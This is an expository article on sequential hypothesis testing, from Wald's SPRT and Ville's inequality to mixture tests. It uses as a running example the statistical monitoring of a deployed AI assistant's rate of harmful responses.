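# Sequential hypothesis tests with composite alternatives, from Wald to the monitoring of deployed AI systems

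## What a monitor has to decide and the statistics it needs

A sequential hypothesis test examines data as they arrive and stops once the evidence suffices for a decision. In a fixed-sample test, the kind most textbooks teach, the analyst chooses the number of observations beforehand. Sequential tests grew out of industrial inspection in the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. They have since spread to clinical trials, online experiments and the monitoring of software in use. In most of these settings the hypotheses are not fully specified, and much of the later theory deals with that difficulty.

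Suppose a developer deploys an AI assistant and promises that at most 1% of its responses are harmful. A rate of 3% or more counts as a failure that must be detected. A grader immediately marks each response as harmful or harmless, and we assume for now that the marks are correct and the responses are independent. The monitor is the program or person that reads the marks and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm or keep reading. A stopping rule is a rule for making this decision from the data seen so far.

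### Hypotheses, errors and evidence

Let $p$ be the probability that a response is harmful. The null hypothesis, which stands until the data contradict it, is $p \le 0.01$. The alternative hypothesis, the set of failures the monitor is meant to detect, is $p \ge 0.03$. Both are composite because each allows a range of values for $p$, and therefore many probability distributions. The hypotheses $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.03$ are simple because each specifies a single distribution. An assistant with a rate of 2% breaks the promise but falls under neither hypothesis. The monitor is not required to detect rates between 1% and 3%, a range statisticians call an indifference zone.

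The false-alarm probability α is the chance that the test ever rejects the null when the null is true, and the miss probability β is the chance that it accepts the null when the alternative is true. Because the hypotheses are composite, a bound on α must hold at every rate up to 1%, and a bound on β must hold at every rate of 3% or more.

A fixed-sample test can meet both demands here. If the monitor waits for 530 responses and rejects the null when ten or more are harmful, both error rates stay below 5%. But by then, an assistant that fails 3% of the time will have produced about 16 harmful responses, and one that fails 20% of the time about 106.

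To do better, the monitor needs a running measure of evidence, such as the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data under one distribution divided by their probability under another. When the ratio compares a harmful-response rate of 3% with a rate of 1%, each harmful response multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, about 0.98. After 100 responses, the ratio is about 3.7 if three were harmful and about 0.4 if only one was.

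Logarithms turn these products into sums. A harmful response adds 1.099 to the log likelihood ratio and a harmless one subtracts 0.0204. If the true rate is 3%, the average gain per response is

$$0.03 \times 1.099 - 0.97 \times 0.0204 \approx 0.0132.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the 3% distribution from the 1% distribution: the expected log likelihood ratio per observation when the numerator's distribution is the true one. For the ratio to rise from 1 to 20, its log must increase by log 20, about 3.0, which takes at least 228 responses on average if the true rate is 3%. If the true rate is 1%, the log ratio falls by about 0.0092 per response, which is the KL divergence in the other direction. Evidence of soundness therefore builds up more slowly than evidence of failure.

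### Why repeated looks fail

Running the ordinary fixed-sample test after every response and stopping at the first significant result causes too many false alarms. In the example, an exact test at the 5% level rejects when a rate of 1% would give at least as many harmful responses as were observed with probability at most 5%. The chance of one or more in five responses is 4.9%, so a single harmful response among the first five triggers a rejection. Up to the 35th response, two harmful ones are enough. After only these 35 responses, an assistant whose rate is exactly at the promised limit of 1% already has an 8.3% chance of having set off a false alarm.

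Statisticians had noticed the general problem with repeated testing by 1940, when William Feller suspected it was behind some results on extra-sensory perception. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace this history in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated tests raise the error rate. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* lists error rates based on their method for tests at a nominal 5% level, and Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* takes its figure for 100 looks from the same work.

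| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

These figures apply to two-sided tests on normally distributed data with known variance, at equally spaced looks. A new simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave very similar figures, 19.5% after ten looks and 37.6% after a hundred. The figures can differ for other kinds of data. For matched pairs in which each pair yields a preference for one of two treatments, Ludbrook gives only 5.5% after ten looks and 22.7% after a hundred. With fewer than six such pairs, no result can reach significance, so the earliest looks cannot produce a false positive. In the assistant example, the earliest looks account for much of the false positive rate.

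Two looks at independent data would give a false rejection 9.75% of the time, but the actual rate is lower because the second look reuses the data from the first. The correlation between the test statistics at looks $j$ and $k$ is $\sqrt{j/k}$ for $j<k$. It is about 0.995 between the 99th and 100th looks, which makes them nearly the same test, and only 0.1 between the first and the 100th.

The same formula shows why unlimited looks make a false rejection certain. Pick out looks at which the sample is each time a hundred times larger than before. Neighbouring statistics then have a correlation of only 0.1, so every one of these looks brings close to a fresh 5% chance of rejection. The probability of escaping them all shrinks roughly like 0.95 multiplied by itself again and again, and it goes to zero. The precise theorem is the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the standardised sum of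 the deviations eventually passes any fixed threshold, with probability one. A stricter threshold therefore only postpones the false alarm. (In the example this applies to an assistant at exactly 1%. For one safer than that, the harmful responses fall ever further behind the 1% line, and a one-sided test may well never reject.)

Repeated looks seriously inflate the false-rejection rate at ordinary sample sizes, even though the rate is still 53% after a thousand looks and reaches certainty only in the limit. A common-sense precaution does not remove the inflation. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, examined users who reject only when the p-value is below 5% and the sample is as large as a sample-size calculator requires for the effect observed so far. With 10,000 observations, their false-rejection rate was still more than twice the nominal rate.

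Medical trials adopted a stricter level for each test to correct for repeated looks at the data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that the overall level stays at 5% over five looks if each test uses a level of 1.58%, and over ten looks if each uses 1.06%. The investigator has to set the number of looks in advance, which suits a trial with a planned end and a committee that meets twice a year. A deployed assistant has no last response, and no constant level above zero can keep the overall level at 5% over an endless series of tests.

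### A gambler's capital and Ville's inequality

The monitor needs a measure of evidence that rarely becomes large under the null, however long monitoring continues. A gambler's capital in a betting game is one such measure. She starts with a capital of 1 and may never go into debt. Before each response, she spends all her capital on tickets whose payoff depends on whether the response is harmful. The tickets are priced so that, if the null is true, none returns more than its price on average. Large growth in her capital is therefore evidence against the null.

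Her capital after $n$ responses, $M_n$, is a test supermartingale: a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and satisfies

$$E[M_n \mid \text{the first } n-1 \text{ responses}] \le M_{n-1}$$

under every distribution in the null. With equality the game is fair and the process is a martingale; with strict inequality the game is unfavourable to the gambler.

The likelihood ratio from above is such a capital. A harmful response triples it and a harmless one reduces it by about 2%. At a true rate of 1%, the expected factor per response is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1, so the game is fair. At 0.5% the factor is 0.99, and lower rates are still worse for her, so one process covers the entire composite null. The responses need not be independent, as long as the chance of harm given everything before stays at or below 1%. At a true rate of 3%, her log capital grows by 0.0132 per response on average.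 Ramdas and colleagues explain that no other way of betting against the simple null has a higher expected log growth when the simple alternative is true.

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how seldom such a gambler gets rich. For any α between 0 and 1, under every distribution in the null,

$$P\left(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

The proof takes a few lines; *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives it in essentially this form. Let $T$ be the first time at which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. Fix a horizon $N$ and let the gambler quit at $T$ or at $N$, whichever comes first. Whether she plays a given round depends only on earlier results, and no round has a positive expected gain, so her expected final capital is at most 1. That capital is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever $T \le N$.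 Hence

$$1 \ge E[M_{\min(T,N)}] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(T \le N).$$

So $P(T \le N) \le \alpha$ for every $N$, and letting $N$ grow gives the result.

*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) describes replaying the game many times and letting every run go on forever. At most a fraction α of the runs ever cross $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for α = 5%. The monitor can therefore check the capital after every response and stop when it reaches 20, or stop for an unrelated reason, such as a software update or a manager's decision, and the chance of a false rejection stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call a method with this property anytime-valid. One early harmful response was enough to reject in the repeated fixed-sample test, but here the monitor needs at least three, because two raise the capital to at most 9.

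How much does this freedom cost? de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turned the inequality into an exact account. For a threshold $b$ and a horizon $N$,

$$1 = b\,P(T \le N) + V + D + R.$$

Here $V$ is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the capital exceeds $b$ on crossing. $D$ is the capital the gambler is expected to lose before crossing because the game is unfavourable, and $R$ is the expected capital on runs that have not crossed by time $N$. Their smallest example has a single round, in which the capital moves from 1 to 4 with probability 0.1, stays at 1 with probability 0.3 and drops to 0 otherwise. For $b = 3$, $b$ times the crossing probability is 0.3, $V$ is 0.1, $D$ is 0.3 and $R$ is 0.3. The crossing probability is therefore 10%, while Ville's bound is 33%.

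In the assistant example at exactly 1%, $D$ is zero because the game is fair, and $R$ vanishes in the long run because the capital shrinks to nothing, so only overshoot remains. The capital crosses the threshold by tripling from below 20, so it lands between 20 and 60, and the lifetime false-alarm probability must lie between 1.7% and 5%. De la Peña and colleagues point out that for a likelihood ratio, $R$ computed under the null equals the probability under the alternative that the test has not rejected by time $N$, so the same identity covers both misses and false alarms. They also use the identity to justify thresholds below $1/\alpha$, though with a composite null any such reduction has to be safe under every distribution in the null.

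Test supermartingales are nearly unavoidable. Ramdas and colleagues report that every anytime-valid method that no other method improves on must rely on nonnegative martingales, though sometimes indirectly. E-processes, which came out of a surge of work on composite nulls that began in 2017, rely on them indirectly and exist even for some nulls too large for any useful test supermartingale.

### Three kinds of guarantee

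Ville's inequality limits the chance that a sound system ever triggers an alarm: $P_p(T < \infty) \le \alpha$ for every $p \le 0.01$, where $T$ is now the time of the alarm. This is the strictest protection against false alarms that a monitor can provide.

Factories and hospitals often accept a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm while the system is sound. A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 responses will probably raise a false alarm some day. If its alarms come at a constant rate, the chance of one is about 10% within the first 1,000 responses and about 63% within the first 10,000. Without a constant rate, the chance of an early false alarm can be much higher. A rule that raises an alarm at once half of the time, and otherwise after 20,000 responses, also has an average run length of about 10,000.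 A bound of α on the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime makes the average run length infinite, because with probability at least 1 − α the alarm never comes.

Neither bound guarantees that the monitor will detect a failure. A gambler who never bets, for example, satisfies Ville's inequality because her capital stays at 1. Catching failures requires an upper bound on the detection delay, the number of observations between the start of a failure and the alarm. This bound depends on the size of the failure. For an assistant that is bad from its first response, the likelihood-ratio monitor with threshold 20 takes on average between 228 and 311 responses to raise an alarm if the rate is 3%, and between 84 and 115 if it is 5%. At 2%, which is inside the indifference zone, it takes more than 1,500.

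The delay also depends on when the failure begins. Suppose the assistant runs at 1% for 1,000 responses and then deteriorates to 3%. During the sound period the gambler's capital typically shrinks to about one ten-thousandth, and she has to win that back before she can approach 20. The alarm then comes more than 900 responses after the change, and a longer sound period would delay it further. A monitor that must react within a fixed average time, whenever the failure starts, cannot let earlier good behaviour offset new evidence of failure. Any new stretch of responses must be able to trigger it, so over an unlimited life an unlucky stretch from a sound assistant eventually will. Such a monitor cannot keep the lifetime bound on false alarms and can provide only a long average run length.

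## 1943–1948: Wald's test between two simple hypotheses

During the Second World War, the American military fired thousands of rounds to test new ordnance. A general told W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often tell much sooner that the new rounds were far better or far worse than hoped. He asked for a mechanical rule that would do the same. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what followed. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman realised that a test built to stop early might beat the best fixed-sample test, even if it would be weaker when run to the full sample. They took the idea to Abraham Wald, who was noncommittal. The next day he called to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. A day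 later he called again to say that they did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig began work in 1929 on inspection schemes that took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and Bartky extended this to many stages in 1943. Wald's first full report dates from the same year, and he published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

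### The two thresholds

In the assistant example, Wald's test tracks the likelihood ratio of 3% against 1%, written $\Lambda_n$ after $n$ responses. The monitor picks an upper threshold $A > 1$ and a lower threshold $B < 1$. It rejects the null as soon as $\Lambda_n \ge A$, accepts it as soon as $\Lambda_n \le B$, and otherwise reads another response. The gambler's test in the previous section had only the upper threshold, so it could never accept the null.

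To connect the thresholds with the error probabilities, consider every sequence of marks on which the test stops and rejects. Each of these sequences is at least $A$ times as probable at 3% as at 1%, because that is the condition for rejecting. Adding up their probabilities at 3% gives the chance of a correct rejection, $1-\beta$, provided the test is certain to stop. Adding them up at 1% gives the false-alarm probability α. Hence $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The sequences that end in acceptance are at most $B$ times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Rearranged, the two inequalities are

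$$A \le \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The argument does not require the responses to be independent. It uses only the two probabilities of each whole sequence.

The inequalities hold for the test's actual error probabilities, but a designer knows only the error probabilities she can tolerate and needs to choose the thresholds. Wald suggested inserting the tolerated α and β and treating the inequalities as equations. For α = β = 0.05, this gives $A = 19$ and $B = 1/19$, or thresholds of ±2.944 on the log likelihood ratio.

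In the example, the monitor only has to count harmful responses. After $n$ responses, it rejects if the count is at least $2.63 + 0.01824n$ and accepts if the count is at most $0.01824n - 2.63$. It can reject as early as the third response, if the first three are all harmful, and three harmful responses are enough to reject at any point up to the 20th response. It can accept as early as the 145th response, if none has been harmful.

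Treating the inequalities as equations changes the errors. Write α′ and β′ for the actual error probabilities of the test with these thresholds. Putting the thresholds back into the inequalities gives

$$\alpha' \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta' \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha'+\beta' \le \alpha+\beta.$$

The third inequality follows from cross-multiplying the original two and adding them. Either error probability can therefore exceed its target, but both cannot do so at once. If both targets are 5%, neither probability can exceed 5.26%. Lehmann, in a textbook chapter reprinted in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann* (2012), considers this excess negligible for targets between 1% and 10%. The only serious risk he sees is that the error probabilities could be much smaller than required, which would make the test needlessly long.

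Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that common software still applies Wald's approximate thresholds, although many trials require a firm bound on false alarms. The possible excess over the false-alarm target also grows with the miss probability the designer allows. If that probability is 20%, a 5% target guarantees only that false alarms stay below 6.25%. Thresholds of $1/\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix this, because by Ville's inequality they keep each error within its own target. When both targets are 5%, the thresholds become 20 and 1/20 instead of 19 and 1/19, which makes the test about 2% longer.

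### Why the test stops

The derivation assumed that the test ends with probability one. It does, because the chance that it is still running after $n$ responses falls at least geometrically in $n$. Let $Z_j$ be the change in the log likelihood ratio caused by response $j$, which is +1.099 for a harmful response and −0.0204 for a harmless one. Let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ changes and $N$ the number of responses at which the test stops.

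While the test is running, $S_n$ lies in an interval of width 2 × 2.944 = 5.89. A run of 289 harmless responses lowers the sum by 5.90, so it ends the test wherever in the interval it began. At a true rate of 1%, a given block of 289 responses is entirely harmless with probability 0.99²⁸⁹, about 5.5%. Blocks that do not overlap are independent, and the test can outlast $i$ of them only if none was such a run. Therefore

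$$P(N > 289\,i) \le 0.945^{\,i}.$$

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proves the general result in the same way. Unless the steps are always zero, they exceed some fixed size in one direction with positive probability, and enough such steps in a row cross any interval. The argument works at every failure rate, including the one at which the sum has no tendency to rise or fall. It shows that $N$ has a finite mean and finite higher moments, but it gives only a very crude estimate of the test's length. The bound above allows an average of about 5,300 responses, while the true average is below 300.

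Charles Stein published this theorem in 1946. Perng, in *Some Extensions of a Theorem of Stein on Cumulative Sums*, states it as follows: $N$ is exponentially bounded whenever the independent, identically distributed steps are not all zero. Heyde, in *Two probability theorems and their application to some first passage problems*, noted that the result is correct but that Stein's proof is flawed because he misread the Markov property of the sums. The block argument avoids this problem because it uses only non-overlapping stretches of data.

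### How long the test takes

With a finite mean established, Wald's equation gives its size:

$$E[S_N] = E[N]\,E[Z].$$

This is obvious for a fixed number of responses. It is less obvious when the data determine the stopping time, because the responses seen by then are no longer typical. For example, every run that ends in rejection ends with a harmful response. The proof uses the fact that $S_N$ is the sum of all $Z_j$ with $j \le N$. Whether the test reaches response $j$ depends only on the first $j-1$ responses, so it is independent of $Z_j$. Response $j$ therefore contributes $E[Z]\,P(N \ge j)$ in expectation, and the probabilities $P(N \ge j)$ add up to $E[N]$.

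Now suppose that the sum lands exactly on a threshold when the test stops. At a true rate of 3% it ends at +2.944 with probability 0.95 and at −2.944 with probability 0.05, which averages 2.650. The mean step is the KL divergence calculated earlier, 0.01316. At 1% the signs are reversed and the mean step is −0.00922. So

$$E_{3\%}[N] \approx \frac{2.650}{0.01316} \approx 201, \qquad E_{1\%}[N] \approx \frac{2.650}{0.00922} \approx 287.$$

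For a fixed-sample test with the same errors, the normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}+\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97}\right)}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 493.$$

The figures of 201 and 287 are also lower limits on the average length of any sequential test with a finite average length and errors of at most 5%. Wald's equation applies to every such test, and the expected final log likelihood ratio at 3% is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the complete record up to stopping. Discarding everything but the verdict cannot increase that divergence. For verdicts that are wrong 5% of the time, the divergence is 0.95 log 19 − 0.05 log 19, which is again 2.650, so the expected final log likelihood ratio must be at least that large for any test with errors of at most 5%.

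### Overshoot

The sum overshoots the upper threshold of 2.944. Each harmful response raises it by 1.099, so it can end anywhere from 2.944 to 4.043 when the test rejects. It barely overshoots the lower threshold, because each harmless response lowers it by only 0.02.

At rates this low, harmful responses arrive almost like a Poisson process, for which the test's error probabilities and run lengths have closed formulas. By these formulas, when the true rate is 3% and the test correctly rejects, the log-likelihood ratio overshoots the threshold by 0.40 on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 28 at the alarm. The actual false-alarm probability is about 3.5% and the miss probability about 5%.

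| Test | Average responses at 3% | Average responses at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, ignoring overshoot | 201 | 287 |
| Sequential, allowing for overshoot | about 230 | about 297 |
| Fixed sample, normal approximation | 493 | 493 |
| Fixed sample, exact | 530 | 530 |

Overshoot lengthens the test by about 14% when the assistant is failing and by 3% when it is sound, but most of the saving over a fixed sample remains. An assistant with a 3% rate of harmful responses produces about seven of them before the sequential test ends, compared with 16 in the fixed sample.

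The extra responses reduce the false-alarm probability to 3.5%, where 5% was allowed. A designer who does not need the extra protection can lower the upper threshold. Lehmann gives exact figures for a test of a 5% rate against a 17% rate, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5% and a miss probability of 10%. The fixed-sample test needs 57 observations. Wald's thresholds produce error probabilities of 3.1% and 9.9% and average lengths of 31.4 observations at the lower rate and 30.0 at the higher. Adjusting the thresholds by trial and error brings the error probabilities to 4.6% and 9.7% and reduces the average lengths to 30.5 and 26.1.

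Some symmetrical cases have no overshoot, and *The sequential probability ratio test* uses these cases to show that the threshold inequalities cannot be improved in general. If the two hypotheses are success rates of 1/3 and 2/3, every observation either doubles or halves the likelihood ratio. With thresholds of 32 and 1/32, the ratio must land exactly on one of them. Both error probabilities are then exactly 1/33, about 3%, and the test takes 14.1 observations on average under either hypothesis. A fixed-sample test needs 23 observations to keep both errors below 5%.

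For other data, David Siegmund and others worked out corrections to Wald's formulas from the theory of Brownian motion and of renewal processes. They become exact only as the permitted errors go to zero. Fischer and Ramdas took another route, which gives guarantees at every error level. Recall the gambler who needs a capital of 20, and suppose that she has 10. Under the original bet, a harmful response takes her to 30, but the last 10 are of no use to her because the test is already over. She can settle for exactly 20 and ask for better terms on a harmless response. At a true rate of 1%, the game stays fair if a harmless response leaves her with 9.90, where the original bet would have left 9.80:

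$$0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 9.90 \approx 10.$$

The modified test never stops later than the original. A two-sided version guarantees that both error probabilities stay within their chosen limits. In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations with normally distributed data, it needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test at every miss probability they tried. Siegmund's corrections did even better on such data, and Fischer and Ramdas recommend using these corrections wherever they apply and are reliable.

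### The chance of an alarm at other rates

So far we have assumed that the assistant's true rate is exactly 1% or exactly 3%. Wald's exponential identity gives the chance of an alarm at any rate $p$.

The idea is to find a power of the likelihood ratio that is a fair game at $p$. Apart from the useless solution $h = 0$, the equation

$$p \cdot 3^h + (1-p)\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^h = 1$$

has one root $h$ for each rate except the one where the mean step is zero. With this $h$, the process $e^{hS_n} = \Lambda_n^h$ has a constant expected value of 1. Stopping a fair game does not make it unfair, given the short tail of $N$ and the limits on $S_n$ before stopping, so

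$$E_p\left[e^{hS_N}\right] = 1.$$

(Wald's identity in its general form allows any exponent $t$ for which the expectation is finite and includes a correction factor, $E[e^{tS_N}\,(E\,e^{tZ})^{-N}] = 1$. The factor drops out for the root $h$.) If the ratio ends at $A$ with probability $L$ and at $B$ otherwise, then $L A^h + (1-L)B^h \approx 1$, which gives

$$L(p) \approx \frac{1-B^h}{A^h-B^h}.$$

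For thresholds of 19 and 1/19, the formula for the chance of rejection simplifies to $1/(1+19^h)$. The chance is 5% at $p = 1\%$, where the root is $h = 1$, and 95% at $p = 3\%$, where the root is $h = -1$.

Lehmann derives the formula differently. Multiplying the true distribution of a response by the $h$-th power of its likelihood ratio gives another probability distribution. For positive $h$, Wald's test of 1% against 3% is also a test of the true distribution against this new one, with thresholds $A^h$ and $B^h$. Treating the usual threshold inequalities as equations then gives the chance of rejection. The same argument works for negative $h$, with the roles of the two thresholds exchanged.

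| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of an alarm, ignoring overshoot | Chance of an alarm, allowing for overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1.82% | 50% | 47% |
| 2% | 62% | 60% |
| 3% | 95% | 95% |
| 4.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At 1.82% the sum has no drift, and with symmetrical thresholds the approximate formula gives each verdict a probability of one half. An assistant at 2%, twice the promised rate, avoids an alarm about four times in ten. This is a drawback of the indifference zone, where the test also takes longest to reach a verdict.

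The chance of an alarm rises with the rate. To prove this without approximation, we can assign every response a random number between 0 and 1 and count the response as harmful if the number lies below the assistant's rate. If two assistants share the same numbers, every response that is harmful for the one with the lower rate is also harmful for the other, so the worse assistant's log likelihood ratio is never lower. Whenever the better assistant triggers an alarm, the worse one has triggered one at the same response or earlier. So a false-alarm bound that holds at 1% also holds at every lower rate, and a miss bound that holds at 3% also holds at every higher rate. For independent responses that are either harmful or harmless, Wald's test between two simple hypotheses thus meets the error requirements of the composite problem. Lehmann proves this for every family of distributions with a monotone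 likelihood ratio, meaning that a higher parameter always shifts the evidence in the same direction.

### The optimality theorem

Wald conjectured early on that no other test could be shorter on average, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. If a competing test's two error probabilities are no larger than those of a sequential probability ratio test between two simple hypotheses, the competitor needs at least as many observations on average under each hypothesis. Such a competitor therefore cannot be faster on average for failing assistants, even if it is slower for sound ones.

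The proof turns the problem into one about costs. Suppose that the assistant is sound (1%) with prior probability π and failing (3%) otherwise. A false alarm costs $w_0$, a miss costs $w_1$ and each response costs $c$ to read. The expected total cost of a test is

$$\pi\left(\alpha w_0 + c\,E_{1\%}[N]\right) + (1-\pi)\left(\beta w_1 + c\,E_{3\%}[N]\right).$$

For any one test, this cost is a straight line in π. The lowest cost achievable by reading at least one response is the lower envelope of many such lines, so it is concave. Rejecting at once costs $\pi w_0$, and accepting at once costs $(1-\pi)w_1$. Near π = 0, rejecting at once costs less than reading any responses, and near π = 1, accepting at once does. If reading is ever worthwhile, it is so exactly when π lies in an interval between two probabilities, π′ and π″.

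A numerical exercise in the MIT notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) shows how the interval arises. Either error costs $20 and each observation costs $1. If π is the probability that the null is true, the cheapest test that takes at least one observation is assumed to have an expected cost of $1 + 5\pi(1-\pi)$ dollars. Setting this equal to $20\pi$, the expected cost of rejecting the null immediately, gives π′ ≈ 0.065, and by symmetry π″ ≈ 0.935. Continuing is cheaper than stopping when π lies between these two values.

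After a response has arrived, its cost is gone whatever the monitor does next. The supply of future responses is the same as before. Only the probability that the assistant is sound has changed, to

$$\pi_n = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\Lambda_n}.$$

So the monitor faces the original problem again, with $\pi_n$ in place of π, and should continue exactly while $\pi_n$ lies between the same π′ and π″. Since $\pi_n$ depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio, the rule has two constant thresholds for $\Lambda_n$, which makes the cheapest procedure a sequential probability ratio test. In the dollar example, starting from even odds, the thresholds are 14.3 and 1/14.3.

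The theorem itself mentions neither costs nor priors, and the last step removes them. For any given thresholds $B < 1 < A$ and any prior π strictly between 0 and 1, there are costs that make precisely this test the cheapest. A competitor with no larger errors cannot have a lower total cost. Its error terms are no larger, so the difference must come from its length:

$$\pi\left(E^*_{1\%}[N]-E_{1\%}[N]\right) + (1-\pi)\left(E^*_{3\%}[N]-E_{3\%}[N]\right) \ge 0,$$

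where the star marks the competitor. This holds for every π between 0 and 1. Letting π approach 1 shows that the competitor is no shorter at 1%, and letting it approach 0 shows the same at 3%.

The original proof had two gaps. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that the proof that the proposed rule was optimal required it to stop with probability one, but the available argument for stopping assumed that the rule was optimal. A later lemma needed an assumption about the two distributions that the original paper had not made. Skibinsky repaired both gaps while keeping the outline of the proof, and the theorem stands. The MIT notes extend the comparison to randomized tests and to tests whose average sample size is infinite under one of the hypotheses.

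The result applies only to two fully specified distributions with independent, identically distributed observations. Its proof assumes that the distribution of future responses stays the same after every response, which fails if harmful responses cluster or the assistant changes over time. The result also covers only tests whose actual error probabilities are no higher than those of Wald's test. With thresholds of 19 and 1/19, that means false-alarm and miss probabilities of at most about 3.5% and 5%. A test that uses the full 5% allowance for false alarms can be shorter than Wald's, as Lehmann's adjusted plan was.

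Finally, the theorem guarantees the shortest average length only at the two chosen rates, although the error bounds also hold for all rates below 1% and above 3%. Lehmann stresses that a test designed for a different alternative would generally have different boundaries, so no single test is fastest against every alternative. If the assistant's true rate is 20%, a test designed for 3% cannot raise an alarm before the third harmful response. A test designed for 20% can raise one at the first, because each harmful response multiplies its likelihood ratio by 20.

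## 1947–1974: tests for a failure of unknown size

### The cost of a wrong guess

Wald's test needs a failure rate to aim at, and a developer seldom knows in advance how badly an assistant will fail. Take the one-sided version of the test, which raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of 3% against 1% reaches 20 and otherwise keeps reading. At a true rate $p$, the log likelihood ratio grows per response by an average of

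$$p\log 3+(1-p)\log\frac{0.97}{0.99}=\mathrm{KL}(p,1\%)-\mathrm{KL}(p,3\%),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is the KL divergence of rate $p$ from rate $q$. A test designed for $p$ itself would grow by $\mathrm{KL}(p,1\%)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(p,3\%)$ is the loss from the wrong guess.

If the true rate is 10%, the growth is 0.0915 per response instead of 0.1445. The test then needs about 33 responses to gain log 20, while a test that knew the rate would need 21. At 2% the growth is 0.0020 instead of 0.0039, and the test needs about 1,520 responses instead of 765. (These figures ignore overshoot, which raises the two averages at 10% to about 38 and 27.)

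Below a rate of 1.82% the growth is negative and the alarm may never come. For an assistant at 1.5%, which exceeds the promised rate by half, Wald's exponential identity has the root $h = 0.345$, so $\Lambda_n^{0.345}$ is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $\Lambda_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most $20^{-0.345}$, about 36%. Even a monitor that runs forever will therefore miss this assistant at least 64% of the time. A test designed for 2% has positive growth at every rate above 1.44%, but it is slower to detect large failure rates and needs 50 responses to catch a rate of 10%.

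### Why the 1% boundary is enough

The remedies below replace the 3% in the numerator and leave the 1% in the denominator alone. For the ratio of 3% against 1%, we saw in the first section that true rates below 1% only make the game worse for the gambler. The same holds for any alternative rate $q$ above 1%, because at a true rate $p$ one response multiplies the ratio by an expected factor of

$$p\,\frac{q}{0.01}+(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{0.99}=1+\frac{(p-0.01)(q-0.01)}{0.01\times 0.99}\le 1\quad\text{whenever } p\le 0.01.$$

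So the ratio of any higher rate against 1% is a test supermartingale for the whole null, and the threshold $1/\alpha$ holds for all of it. (Composite nulls do not always have such a boundary point, and the search for a substitute led to the theory of least-favourable pairs.)

### Averaging over the possible rates

In his 1947 book, Wald handled the unknown parameter by averaging the likelihood over its possible values with a weight function. The gambler from the first section can do the same by dividing her initial capital equally among three accounts, which bet on rates of 2%, 3% and 10% respectively. While the assistant is sound, no account has a positive expected gain, so neither does their total, and the total reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

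The total is never less than any single account. Each account starts with a third of the capital, so an alarm comes at the latest when one of the three likelihood ratios reaches 60. Splitting the capital therefore adds at most log 3, about 1.1, to the log-likelihood ratio needed for an alarm, whichever of the three rates is true.

| True rate | Test designed for 3% | Three accounts, at most | Test that knows the rate |
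|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,520 | 1,046 | 765 |
| 3% | 228 | 311 | 228 |
| 10% | 33 | 28 | 21 |

The figures are average numbers of responses, again ignoring overshoot. The three accounts take 83 more responses than the test based on a guess of 3% when that guess is right, and about 470 fewer when the rate is 2%.

In general the gambler can spread her capital over a continuum of rates with a density $w$, called a prior or mixing distribution:

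$$M_n=\int \Lambda_n^{(q)}\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where $\Lambda_n^{(q)}$ is the likelihood ratio of rate $q$ against 1%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces this method of mixtures to Ville in 1939 and Wald in 1945. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators, among them Donald Darling and David Siegmund, developed it from the late 1960s into tests that can run forever. For binary data the usual weights follow a beta distribution, which gives the integral a simple formula; *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) works through this case.

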